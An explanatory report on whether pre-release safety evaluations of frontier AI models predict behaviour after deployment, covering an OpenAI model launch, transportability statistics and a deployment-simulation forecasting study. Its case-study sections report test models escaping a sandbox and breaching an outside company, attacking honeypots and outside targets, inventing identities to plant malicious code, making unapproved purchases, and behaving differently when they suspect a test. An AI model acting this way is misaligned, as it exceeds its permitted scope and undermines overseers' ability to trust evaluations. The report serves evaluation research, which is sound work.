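# Do Pre-Deployment Evaluations of Frontier AI Models Predict What Happens After Release?

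## What do tests before release measure, and what are they used to predict?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model close to the limit of what current systems can do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test these models before releasing them to the public, often with help from outside specialists. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. These tests are called pre-deployment evaluations, a term that also covers tests done before a developer uses a model internally. The deployment outcome is what the model does once people use it, and what follows from that. A test result transfers when it supports a correct prediction about a stated deployment outcome.

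In most evaluations, evaluators give the model a context and a grader labels its response. The context is everything the model receives before it responds, including instructions, the conversation so far, tools, and the state of any files or services it can reach. Recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and many can also act, for instance by running commands or sending email. Models that act over many steps run inside a scaffold, the software that supplies their instructions, tools and memory. The grader is sometimes a program that checks for a hidden string, or a human expert, but often it is a second language model with a written rubric. The misbehaviour rate is the share of responses that the grader labels as a given kind of misbehaviour. At release the developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and the safeguards.

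### How GPT-6 Astra got from testing to launch

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a well-documented example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rules for the release. It tracks three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. The framework calls for safeguards before a High model is released, and for safeguards during development as well if a model is Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership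 decides whether to accept them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Testing changed the schedule for OpenAI's Astra model about a month before launch. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was Critical, but the uncertainty was enough for it to pause internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

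OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents the tests behind the final rating. One was ExploitBench, which gives the model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and scores how far it gets towards running its own code on the target. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the vulnerabilities may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability but recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a second test set from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this set was 31.5 percent, and it also found and exploited two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

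Experts then tested Astra on a real browser and a real operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours, though the build it attacked turned out to lack some production protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra compromised the operating system within 12 hours. The evidence was mixed. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI weighed the benchmarks and the expert trials together and announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

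Other tests fed other parts of the decision.

| Tests | Result for Astra | What the result informed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit benchmarks and expert-led attacks | Working exploits against a browser and an operating system | Critical cyber rating, stronger safeguards, restricted access to advanced cyber work |
| Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting | Above OpenAI's indicative threshold on three | High rating in biology and chemistry |
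| Four tests of biological prediction and design | Below the indicative threshold on all four | No Critical rating in biology and chemistry |
| AI research tasks, including 41 real debugging problems | 78% on debugging, below the indicative threshold | Rating below High for self-improvement |
| Tests of whether the model respects restrictions | Fewer violations than GPT-5.6 Sol | Confidence in wide release |
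| Attempts to defeat the safeguards | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria from four outside firms | Judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it within days.

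### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The browser trial tested capability, meaning what a model can do. Evaluators in such a test want the model's best performance, so they may use a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse. OpenAI still describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63 percent correctly, below the expert baseline of 80 percent. To be cautious, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises the score to 90 percent. Without this adjustment, Astra would have passed two of the four High thresholds in biology instead of three.

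Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has several options. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gave models a similar opportunity to go beyond their assignment. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which the model must recover a hidden string called a flag, and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that was outside the assignment. A well-behaved model should leave this "honeypot" alone even if it keeps failing at the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs.

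A safeguard test measures the protections around the model, including its training to refuse, the classifiers that block dangerous answers, and the monitors that watch for misuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, sent harmful and harmless biology requests to a safeguarded version of Astra. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and let through 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent. Both rates matter because a system that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests.

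In 2025, OpenAI could still write that its models' own limitations had made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. That argument no longer held once Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, so the case for release had to rest on tests of propensity and safeguards instead. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less of the model's misbehaviour to monitors than its predecessor's had. It said it was still confident in a wide release because Astra had a better record of respecting restrictions, which is also evidence about propensity.

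### Four claims a result can support

The easiest claim to establish is that a behaviour is possible, because one success proves it, as with the browser exploit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, placed Astra in simulations of hard cybersecurity tests where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. These results show that the behaviour is possible, at least in a simulation, but the institute does not yet know how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake affected what it did.

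Developers would often prefer to claim a bound, meaning that the rate of some behaviour stays below a stated level. The honeypot test found no attacks, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, since the test involved two planted services during unusually difficult challenges. The institute's result supports that caution, because its test also looked for attacks on targets outside the assignment, but in a different setting, and found 60. A bound holds for the contexts that evaluators sampled, and how tight it can be depends on how many runs they made.

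Tests are also used to forecast how often something will occur. OpenAI did this with deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with the unreleased model. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept everything before the final turn fixed, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools. A monitor graded each turn for severity from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (about 63 per 100,000 tasks), and Sol received 73 (about 135 per 100,000).

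One forecast is that Astra will misbehave about half as often as Sol, and another is that it will do so about 63 times per 100,000 tasks. The relative forecast is more reliable, because a grader that misses a third of all bad turns from both models makes the absolute rate too low but doesn't change the ratio. OpenAI uses the exercise mainly for relative forecasts, and as a signal about use inside the company, since outside customers bring different work. How close such forecasts come to the rates later observed has to be measured after release.

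Release rules depend on the remaining claim, that a model does not cross a threshold for harm. This claim is also the furthest from what graders record. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common ways developers reach it. They may show that the new model scores below an older one already considered safe, or that it lacks a skill experts regard as a bottleneck to causing harm. They may also have one group of people act out a large part of a threat scenario with the model and another group do so without it, then compare how far each gets.

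OpenAI's biological design tests follow the bottleneck approach. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein called SHP2 alter its function. Astra scored 0.40 on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction. OpenAI had set the cutoff at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, though it concedes that setting such a cutoff is difficult. The Critical threshold itself, however, concerns whether the model could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, or could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

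*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what evaluators must assume to conclude from test results that a model cannot cause harm. They must assume that they have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, and that their tests have drawn out its full ability. When one task stands in for a dangerous one, they must also assume that a model that fails the first would fail the second, which is false if the model could cause the harm another way. Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people, whose methods experts can study. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, since it might find routes that no human considered. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions.

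### From a graded response to an effect on people

Tests grade an AI agent's responses to measure behaviour such as buying something the user did not approve. On OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8 percent for Astra.

Behaviour in a product also depends on the safeguards added to the model. By default, users get an agent with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask. With the policy in place, Sol's rate dropped to 7.4 percent and Astra's to 4.3 percent, so most of the difference between the two models disappeared without any change to either. The product also includes a monitor that can pause the agent, but because it runs while the agent works, a purchase may go through before it intervenes.

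The effect on the user comes later still. They may notice the charge and cancel it, or they may lose the money, and the grading does not capture which happens.

The last step is longer for misuse, because a correct answer to a virology question leads to harm only if it reaches someone who wants to cause harm, can carry out the laboratory work, and isn't stopped. This is why some developers run human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. These studies cost more and come closer to measuring actual harm, but they still don't measure it.

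A prediction can be about any of these steps. It can be about graded responses ("Astra will make an unapproved purchase in fewer than 5 percent of these test tasks"), a product ("Fewer than one ChatGPT session in 10,000 will include an unapproved purchase"), or people ("Customers will lose less money to agents' mistakes than they did last year"). Someone could be right about the first and wrong about the other two, because customers might give the agent riskier errands or use it far more.

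Results on test tasks are hard to extend to product sessions because evaluators often choose difficult cases on purpose. OpenAI built its main set of safety conversations around situations that its existing models were handling badly, after earlier sets had become too easy to show differences between models. It says of this set, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Its factual accuracy test uses conversations in which users had already reported an error. The workplace tasks above are also adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files.

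For example, if a model failed on 10 percent of a hard test set, and prompts like those appeared in one in 10,000 real conversations, they would account for one failure per 100,000 conversations. The test measures only the 10 percent failure rate, not how often such prompts appear in real use or how often the model fails on other prompts.

Hard prompt sets are better for comparing models, but the choice of prompts can also bias the comparison. On one fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving dangerous help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent and Astra refused 97.3 percent. Attacker models had written those prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so Sol's low score is unsurprising. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had not helped generate Astra's training data, which makes Astra's high score more informative about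 how it would handle new attacks.

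## When can a test result stand in for what happens after release?

Evaluators can adjust the score from a hard test set to estimate how a model will perform in ordinary use if they know how common hard prompts are there. The arithmetic is simple, but the adjustment works only if the model fails equally often on the same kind of prompt in testing and in ordinary use, which is harder to establish.

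A test result is evidence about the deployment outcome if the model's behavior is the only thing that connects the two.

A test result can also be a poor guide to what happens after release if the model recognises the test and behaves differently in it. The developer may train the model on the test, or pick the candidate that scores best, so that the score improves more than behaviour outside the test. People may also react to the model or its published results, for example by giving riskier tasks to an agent with a good safety record.

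Statisticians call this the problem of external validity, or whether a finding from one setting holds in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that researchers mostly list threats, or reasons a finding might not carry over, and seldom state the assumptions under which it would. Because explicit assumptions invite criticism, they write, researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers publish and defend their assumptions would address the same habit in AI testing.

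Six assumptions matter for the step from a test to a deployed rate. Some of them come straight out of the arithmetic.

### From a test score to a deployed rate

Let X be the context. Let Y be 1 if the grader labels the response a failure, and 0 if not. Let S be the setting, either test or deployment. Evaluators sort contexts into kinds, such as hard and ordinary prompts, and x is one of these kinds. P(x | deployment) is the share of contexts in deployment that are of kind x, and P(Y = 1 | x, deployment) is the model's failure rate on contexts of that kind in deployment.

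To get the deployed failure rate, multiply how often each kind of context occurs by how often the model fails on it, and add up the results:

P(Y = 1 | deployment) = Σₓ P(x | deployment) × P(Y = 1 | x, deployment)

This is true of any model because it is just the rule for taking averages. But nobody can observe the last term before release. Evaluators use P(Y = 1 | x, test) in its place, which is correct if the two are equal for every x. Statisticians write this condition as Y ⊥ S | X, which means that someone who knows the context learns nothing more about the label by also knowing whether the case came from the test.

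That equality has two parts, because Y is a label that a grader gives to a response. The same-response condition is that the model behaves the same way in the test and in deployment when given the same context. The same-measurement condition is that the grader labels the same response the same way in both.

Evaluators also need a test result for every kind of context that users will bring. This is the overlap condition: wherever P(x | deployment) is above zero, P(x | test) must be above zero too. When all three conditions hold, evaluators can compute the deployed rate from test results and the deployed mix of contexts:

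P(Y = 1 | deployment) = Σₓ P(x | deployment) × P(Y = 1 | x, test)

With n graded test prompts, the same calculation becomes a weighted average:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × yᵢ, where w(x) = P(x | deployment) / P(x | test)

A test prompt gets a weight above one if its kind is more common in deployment than in the test, and below one if it is less common.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the link between input and outcome unchanged. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed how to fit a statistical model under such a shift. If the model's form is only an approximation, the best weight for each training example in large samples is the ratio of its input's frequency in the new mix to its frequency in the old one. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation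 by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, used this ratio to estimate a trained model's errors, and proved that the weighted estimate is almost exactly right on average for any kind of model. In one simulation, they centred the training inputs on 1 and the new inputs on 2, then used held-back training data to choose among versions of a model. Weighting reduced the chosen version's average error on the new inputs from 0.356 to 0.077, close to the 0.069 that a perfect choice would have given.

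The weights must be finite, which is the overlap condition again, but even finite weights can be too large. If a kind of context makes up half of deployment but only one in 1,000 test prompts, its weight is 500, so a single grading mistake there counts 500 times. Sugiyama and colleagues describe a way to shrink large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

The same-response condition does not help much on its own. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes cases where the link between input and outcome stays fixed and some rule would do well in both settings. In such cases, a program that learns from the first setting can still have a more than 50% chance of getting most cases in the second wrong, because the inputs differ too much.

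### A worked example

Suppose half the prompts in a test set are hard and half are ordinary. The model fails on 10 percent of the hard ones and 0.1 percent of the ordinary ones. The raw score is:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

In deployment, only 0.1 percent of prompts are hard. The predicted rate is:

0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.1% = 0.1099%

That is about 110 failures per 100,000 prompts, so the raw score was too high by a factor of 46. In the weighted score, each hard test prompt counts as 0.002 of a prompt and each ordinary one as 1.998.

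About 91 percent of the predicted failures come from ordinary prompts. In a test of 1,000 prompts, 500 would be ordinary, and at a 0.1 percent failure rate evaluators should expect an average of 0.5 failures among them. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the failure rate for ordinary prompts, which this test measures badly. Hard prompts are good for finding failures, but forecasting the overall rate requires many more ordinary prompts.

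Now suppose the same-response condition fails on hard prompts. The model fails on 10 percent of them in the test but on 50 percent in deployment, perhaps because it is more careful when it recognises a test. The deployed rate becomes:

0.001 × 50% + 0.999 × 0.1% = 0.1499%

The test understated the failure rate on hard prompts by a factor of five, but the overall rate rises by only about a third because hard prompts are so rare. If the model instead failed five times as often on ordinary prompts, the overall rate would be about 0.51 percent. The overall rate can also mislead if the failures on hard prompts are the dangerous ones, because it mostly hides their increase from 10 to 50 per 100,000 prompts.

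Now suppose the failure rates are the original ones, but 1 percent of deployed contexts are of a kind that nobody tested, such as requests that use a new tool. The other 99 percent have the same mix as before and contribute 0.99 × 0.1099%, or about 0.109 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. The untested 1 percent could add between 0 points, if the model never fails there, and 1 point, if it always does. The deployed failure rate is therefore between about 0.11 and 1.11 percent. Running more of the old prompts would not narrow this range, because its width equals the untested share.

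According to *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025), Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990 independently derived worst-case ranges like this one for treatment effects. Their bounds need no overlap, only an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the untested cases. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assumes that similar cases have similar outcomes, with a limit on how fast the outcome can change from one case to the next. A strict limit makes the range much narrower, and loosening the limit widens it back to the worst case. In the example, an evaluator who could justify a ceiling of 20 percent on the failure rate in the untested contexts could lower the upper bound from 1.11 percent to about 0.31 percent. Such a ceiling is hard to justify for language models, because a small change in wording can turn a refusal into a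 full answer.

### What counts as the same context

If X included everything the model receives, the same-response condition would hold almost by definition. A language model's response depends only on its context, so the same model with the same settings has the same chance of giving each response to a given context in testing and in deployment. But overlap would nearly always fail, because two long conversations are almost never identical. Evaluators therefore have to group contexts into kinds, and the same-response condition becomes the claim that any remaining differences between test and deployment within a group don't affect how often the model fails.

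Sorting requests into finer groups makes the same-response condition easier to meet but the overlap condition harder. Suppose evaluators put all requests to delete files in one group. Tidy invented file names in the test may reveal to the model that it is being tested, and it may be more careful than it would be with a real user. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives this gap in behaviour on the same task its name and a measure. If evaluators instead put requests with tidy invented names in a separate group, the model would behave consistently within that group, but real users would hardly ever send such requests, so the test would have little overlap with deployment.

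Statistics alone cannot settle which groups to use, as Pearl and Bareinboim show with a medical example. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can weight the Los Angeles effects by New York's ages, as in the formula above. But suppose they recorded only how well people speak the language, not their age, and that this also differs between the cities. The recorded data can look the same whether the difference arises because New Yorkers are older or because they are the same age but learn the language younger. The Los Angeles average may be wrong for New York in the first case but is already right in the second.

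Topic labels on prompts can mislead in this way. Suppose a model gives dangerous help mainly to people who hide a harmful purpose, and such people ask about virology more than most users do. Before exams, students ask more virology questions. An evaluator who reweights the test results by topic would then predict more dangerous answers, although the number of people with a harmful purpose has not changed.

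Pearl and Bareinboim record assumptions of this kind in a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square marked S points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. If S doesn't point to a variable, its mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. For an evaluation, the main arrows run from context to response and from response to label.

- An S arrow into the context means that the test and deployment have different mixes, which reweighting can correct.
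- An S arrow into the response means that the model may behave differently on the same kind of context, and reweighting cannot correct that.
- An S arrow into the label means the same for the grader.

If S points at every variable, no test result carries over. If the outcome does not depend on S once the recorded variables are known, those variables are "S-admissible" and the weighting formula is valid. Sometimes a result carries over without weighting, which Pearl and Bareinboim call direct transportability.

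The same framework applies to a model release if the "treatment" is switching users to the new model. The effect to predict is the new model's failure rate, and the contexts correspond to the patients' ages.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the error from reweighting for the wrong kind of change. They estimated the F1 score (a single number that combines missed cases and false alarms) of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When they simulated customers becoming less active, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. They then simulated a database fault that recorded many active customers as inactive. Activity fell in the data again, but reweighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change,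 because the customers were as likely to leave as before and only the records were wrong. Logs of AI conversations have the same weakness wherever they leave out part of what the model received, such as the state of a file or the reply from a tool.

Evaluators have a few options when overlap, called positivity in medicine, fails. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews them for clinical studies. Researchers can restrict the prediction to people like those in the study, but then it no longer answers the original question. They can ignore the variable on which overlap fails, which is safe only if that variable hardly matters. The paper proposes filling the gap with a simulation model, which makes the prediction depend on the simulation's assumptions.

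OpenAI took the first option in its main study of deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, among other traffic, so they describe their rates as most representative of the traffic that remained.

### Measurement, reuse, reaction and clustering

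Medical researchers use similar conditions. Degtiar and Rose (2021) point out in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* that a study can differ from its target in its subjects, setting, treatment and the way it measures outcomes. Most correction methods adjust only for differences between subjects and assume there are no others. Reweighting test prompts has the same limit, since it corrects only the mix of contexts.

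The same-measurement condition allows the grader to make mistakes, as long as it makes them equally often before and after release. Suppose 1 percent of responses are bad in both settings, but the grader catches 90 percent of them in the test and 60 percent in deployment, perhaps because real conversations are longer and messier. The measured rate of bad responses will fall from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, and the model will seem to have improved when only the grader's accuracy has changed.

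Graders can also fail when the model they are grading changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) corrects a language-model judge's scores using one system's responses, then checks whether the correction still works on other systems. For one system, labelled "unhelpful", the corrected scores were off by 0.31 on average, which biased any absolute estimate for it. The paper also warns against letting a model judge its own answers without this check, because it may favour them.

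The fresh-test condition is that nobody used the test to train the model or to choose it among candidates. Formally, the model must be statistically independent of the test prompts. Sugiyama and colleagues' proof relies on this condition because it scores each item with a model that was not trained on that item. A developer can break the condition without training on any test prompts. Suppose ten candidate models all have a true failure rate of 1 percent, and the developer gives each of them 1,000 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Each candidate should fail about ten times, but the winner will average between five and six failures because the developer picked the luckiest. On 1,000 new prompts, it should fail about ten times. OpenAI tried to restore this condition for Astra with a second set of exploit tasks built from newer vulnerabilities.

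The no-reaction condition is that P(x | deployment) stays the same regardless of which model the developer releases or what results it publishes. Pearl and Bareinboim's New York formula works because a treatment cannot change anyone's age. When the treatment can change the variable, as a drug can change cholesterol, the weights must describe people under the treatment. For a new model, the weights must describe the contexts users will bring once they have it. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) makes each weight depend on the released model, so every new model needs new weights.

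In the worked example, suppose users come to trust the new model and bring it ten times as many hard prompts, so that these make up 1 percent of the total. The overall failure rate rises from 0.11 to about 0.20 percent, even though the model still fails on each kind of prompt exactly as often as it did in the test. A forecast can itself contribute to such a change, an effect researchers call performative prediction.

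Before release, developers can only estimate the mix of contexts in which a model will be used. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that specifying a probability distribution over prompts does not show that future prompts will follow it, since future prompts depend on users' choices, the interface and the model's own answers. Deployment simulation uses conversations with an older model, which assumes that users will have similar conversations with the new one. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts are conditional on those earlier conversations and are not evidence about what happens after a sudden change in what a model can do.

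The last condition is that cases are independent, meaning that failures occur separately enough for the number of cases to measure the amount of evidence. Williams and colleagues' statistical tests treat each sampled conversation as independent, which is less reasonable when evaluators run the same prompt many times. If they run each prompt m times and the results for one prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n results carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 100 prompts run 100 times each give 10,000 results, but with a correlation of 0.5 these carry about as much information as 198 independent results.

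This clustering makes the estimate less certain but does not shift it on average. The added uncertainty matters most for claims that a failure is rare. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks and contexts when calculating it. Separate studies can also be dependent, for instance if their test sets come from the same data.

### What developers can check, and when

*Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) says that similar assumptions in medicine are generally untestable and that researchers have to judge them from knowledge of the subject. AI developers are better placed because they can run the same model on the same context as often as they like and can later observe deployment.

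| Condition | What evaluators can check before release | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Same-response | Whether signs of a test change the model's behaviour, and whether replays of an older model match its real record | The new model's behaviour with real users |
| Overlap | Whether the test covers what users brought to the last model | Contexts that come with new tools or new users |
| Same-measurement | The grader's errors on test responses and on older real conversations, compared with human labels | Its errors on the new model's real responses |
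| Fresh-test | The training data, and the record of how the developer chose the model | Nothing, if the records are complete |
| No-reaction | How the mix of contexts changed after earlier releases | How it changes this time |
| Independent-cases | How strongly results cluster by prompt | Failures that spread among users, such as a shared jailbreak |

When evaluators can't check an assumption, they can still calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the developer in the worked example would delay release if the deployed failure rate reached 0.2 percent. Even if the model failed on every hard prompt, the rate would be 0.1999 percent, so an error about hard prompts alone could not reverse the decision. A rise in the failure rate on ordinary prompts from 0.1 to about 0.19 percent would reverse it, so the developer should focus on checking those prompts.

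After release, developers can also work out which condition failed. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose behavior they had forecast from conversations with GPT-5.2. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and compared the result with its recorded behavior. Both used the same contexts, so any gap must come from the replay environment, such as tools that respond differently. They then compared the replay on GPT-5.4's conversations with the replay on GPT-5.2's to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked for. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Such a mismatch breaks the same-response condition because the model receives different responses as it continues from the same saved conversation.

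The two errors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that every condition held. A developer who relies on the errors cancelling may get an inaccurate forecast for the next model.

The no-reaction condition is hard to check even after release, because rates also change for other reasons. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between models. Updates to the system prompt, the product's standing instructions to the model, may explain part of that variation.

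### What each kind of claim needs

The claim that a behaviour is possible needs the least evidence, since one correctly graded success proves it for the tested context. To say that the behaviour can also happen after release, evaluators must show that users could produce such a context and that the released model would respond in the same way. They don't need to know how common the context is, and clustering doesn't matter. Reuse of the test affects only how the claim should be worded, because a model that has memorised an exploit can produce it but may be unable to find another.

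An upper bound on the failure rate after release needs overlap, because an untested kind of context could have any failure rate. It also needs a fresh test and cases separate enough to show how tight the bound is. The same-response and same-measurement conditions need to hold in only one direction. The deployed model must fail no more often than the tested one, and the grader must be no more lenient in the test than after release.

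A bound can also hold after some reactions by users or attackers. If the model fails on at most 10 percent of every kind of context, no change in the mix of those kinds can push the overall rate above 10 percent. A bound on each kind of context is therefore more robust than a bound on the average, though usually much looser. It no longer applies if users or attackers find a new kind of context.

A forecast of an absolute rate needs all six conditions, and it is wrong if it is either too high or too low. A relative forecast needs less, since grading errors common to both models cancel out, but it still needs the right mix of contexts. For example, a second model might fail on 5 percent of hard prompts and 0.2 percent of ordinary ones. On the half-and-half test, it would fail on 2.6 percent of prompts, against 5.05 percent for the model in the worked example, and would look about twice as good.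 In deployment, it would fail on about 0.20 percent of prompts, against 0.11 percent for the first model, which is nearly twice as bad.

A claim that a model stays below a threshold for harm must meet at least the conditions for a bound, for each ability that could lead to the harm. If developers base the claim on a comparison with an older model, or on a trial with people, those results must also transfer. None of the six conditions covers the step from the model's behaviour to the harm, which needs its own evidence. Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported steps may not together support a conclusion. For instance, the first may end with a model tested alone, while the second begins with people using a product.

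## How accurate have forecasts made before release been?

Checking a forecast requires measuring the same thing before and after release. System cards are published at launch, so they can include only the first measurement. Williams and colleagues reported both measurements for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. For 15 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the forecast was within a factor of two of the rate observed after release, but one forecast was 21 times too low. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

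### How the simulation works for chat

Deployment simulation for ChatGPT has five steps.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
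4. The researchers add anything important to their list, fix the grader's written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and count. If the grader labels 25 of every 100,000 new responses as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for the population of Peru, got an answer, and then asked how much the population had grown since 2000. The simulation keeps both questions and the first answer, and has GPT-5.4 answer the second question. The user never sees that new answer, so the simulation can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

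Freezing the graders in the fourth step helps ensure that the forecast and observed rates are measured the same way. A developer who could rewrite the graders' instructions after release might unintentionally move the observed rate towards the forecast. The grader in this study was GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, which labelled only the last response in each conversation. For misaligned behaviour such as deceiving the user, it could also read the chain of thought. The study therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict how often its grader will label a response as misbehaviour, which may differ from how often the model actually misbehaves.

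### The releases and the rival forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Each forecast starts from the previous model's conversations, so the four releases yield three forecasts. The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect and fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecast before looking at the outcomes.

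Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as hate, sexual content, and encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine concern misaligned behaviour and awareness of being tested. They include inventing a tool's results and falsely claiming that a task is finished or that work is continuing in the background.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses each rate from the previous model as the forecast for the new one. This takes no extra work and is hard to improve on when successive models behave alike.

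The other method uses the hard-prompt tests from OpenAI's system cards, which cover nine of the 20 categories. To convert these scores into deployed rates, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category between the logarithm of the test score and the logarithm of the deployed rate across GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then used the line to predict the deployed rate for GPT-5.4. Each line has two parameters estimated from only three points, so the converted forecasts rest on little data.

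### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

Forecasting whether a rate will rise or fall requires only two simulated rates, one for the old model and one for the new. In the hate category, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. The real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the simulation correctly predicted an increase but understated its size.

Both methods cover the same nine categories in each of the three forecasts, for a total of 27 changes. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20, and the hard-prompt tests 16. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and of these the simulation got 12 right and the hard-prompt tests 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard-prompt tests 9 times. Neither did much better than chance on these, which is unsurprising when a rate moves from,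 say, 11.3 to 11.4.

Three of the six large changes that the hard-prompt tests got wrong were in extremism. Every model had scored zero failures on the extremism test, so it predicted no change each time, and the study counts a tie as a miss. This is a weakness of the test, because it cannot show which model is worse when none of them fail.

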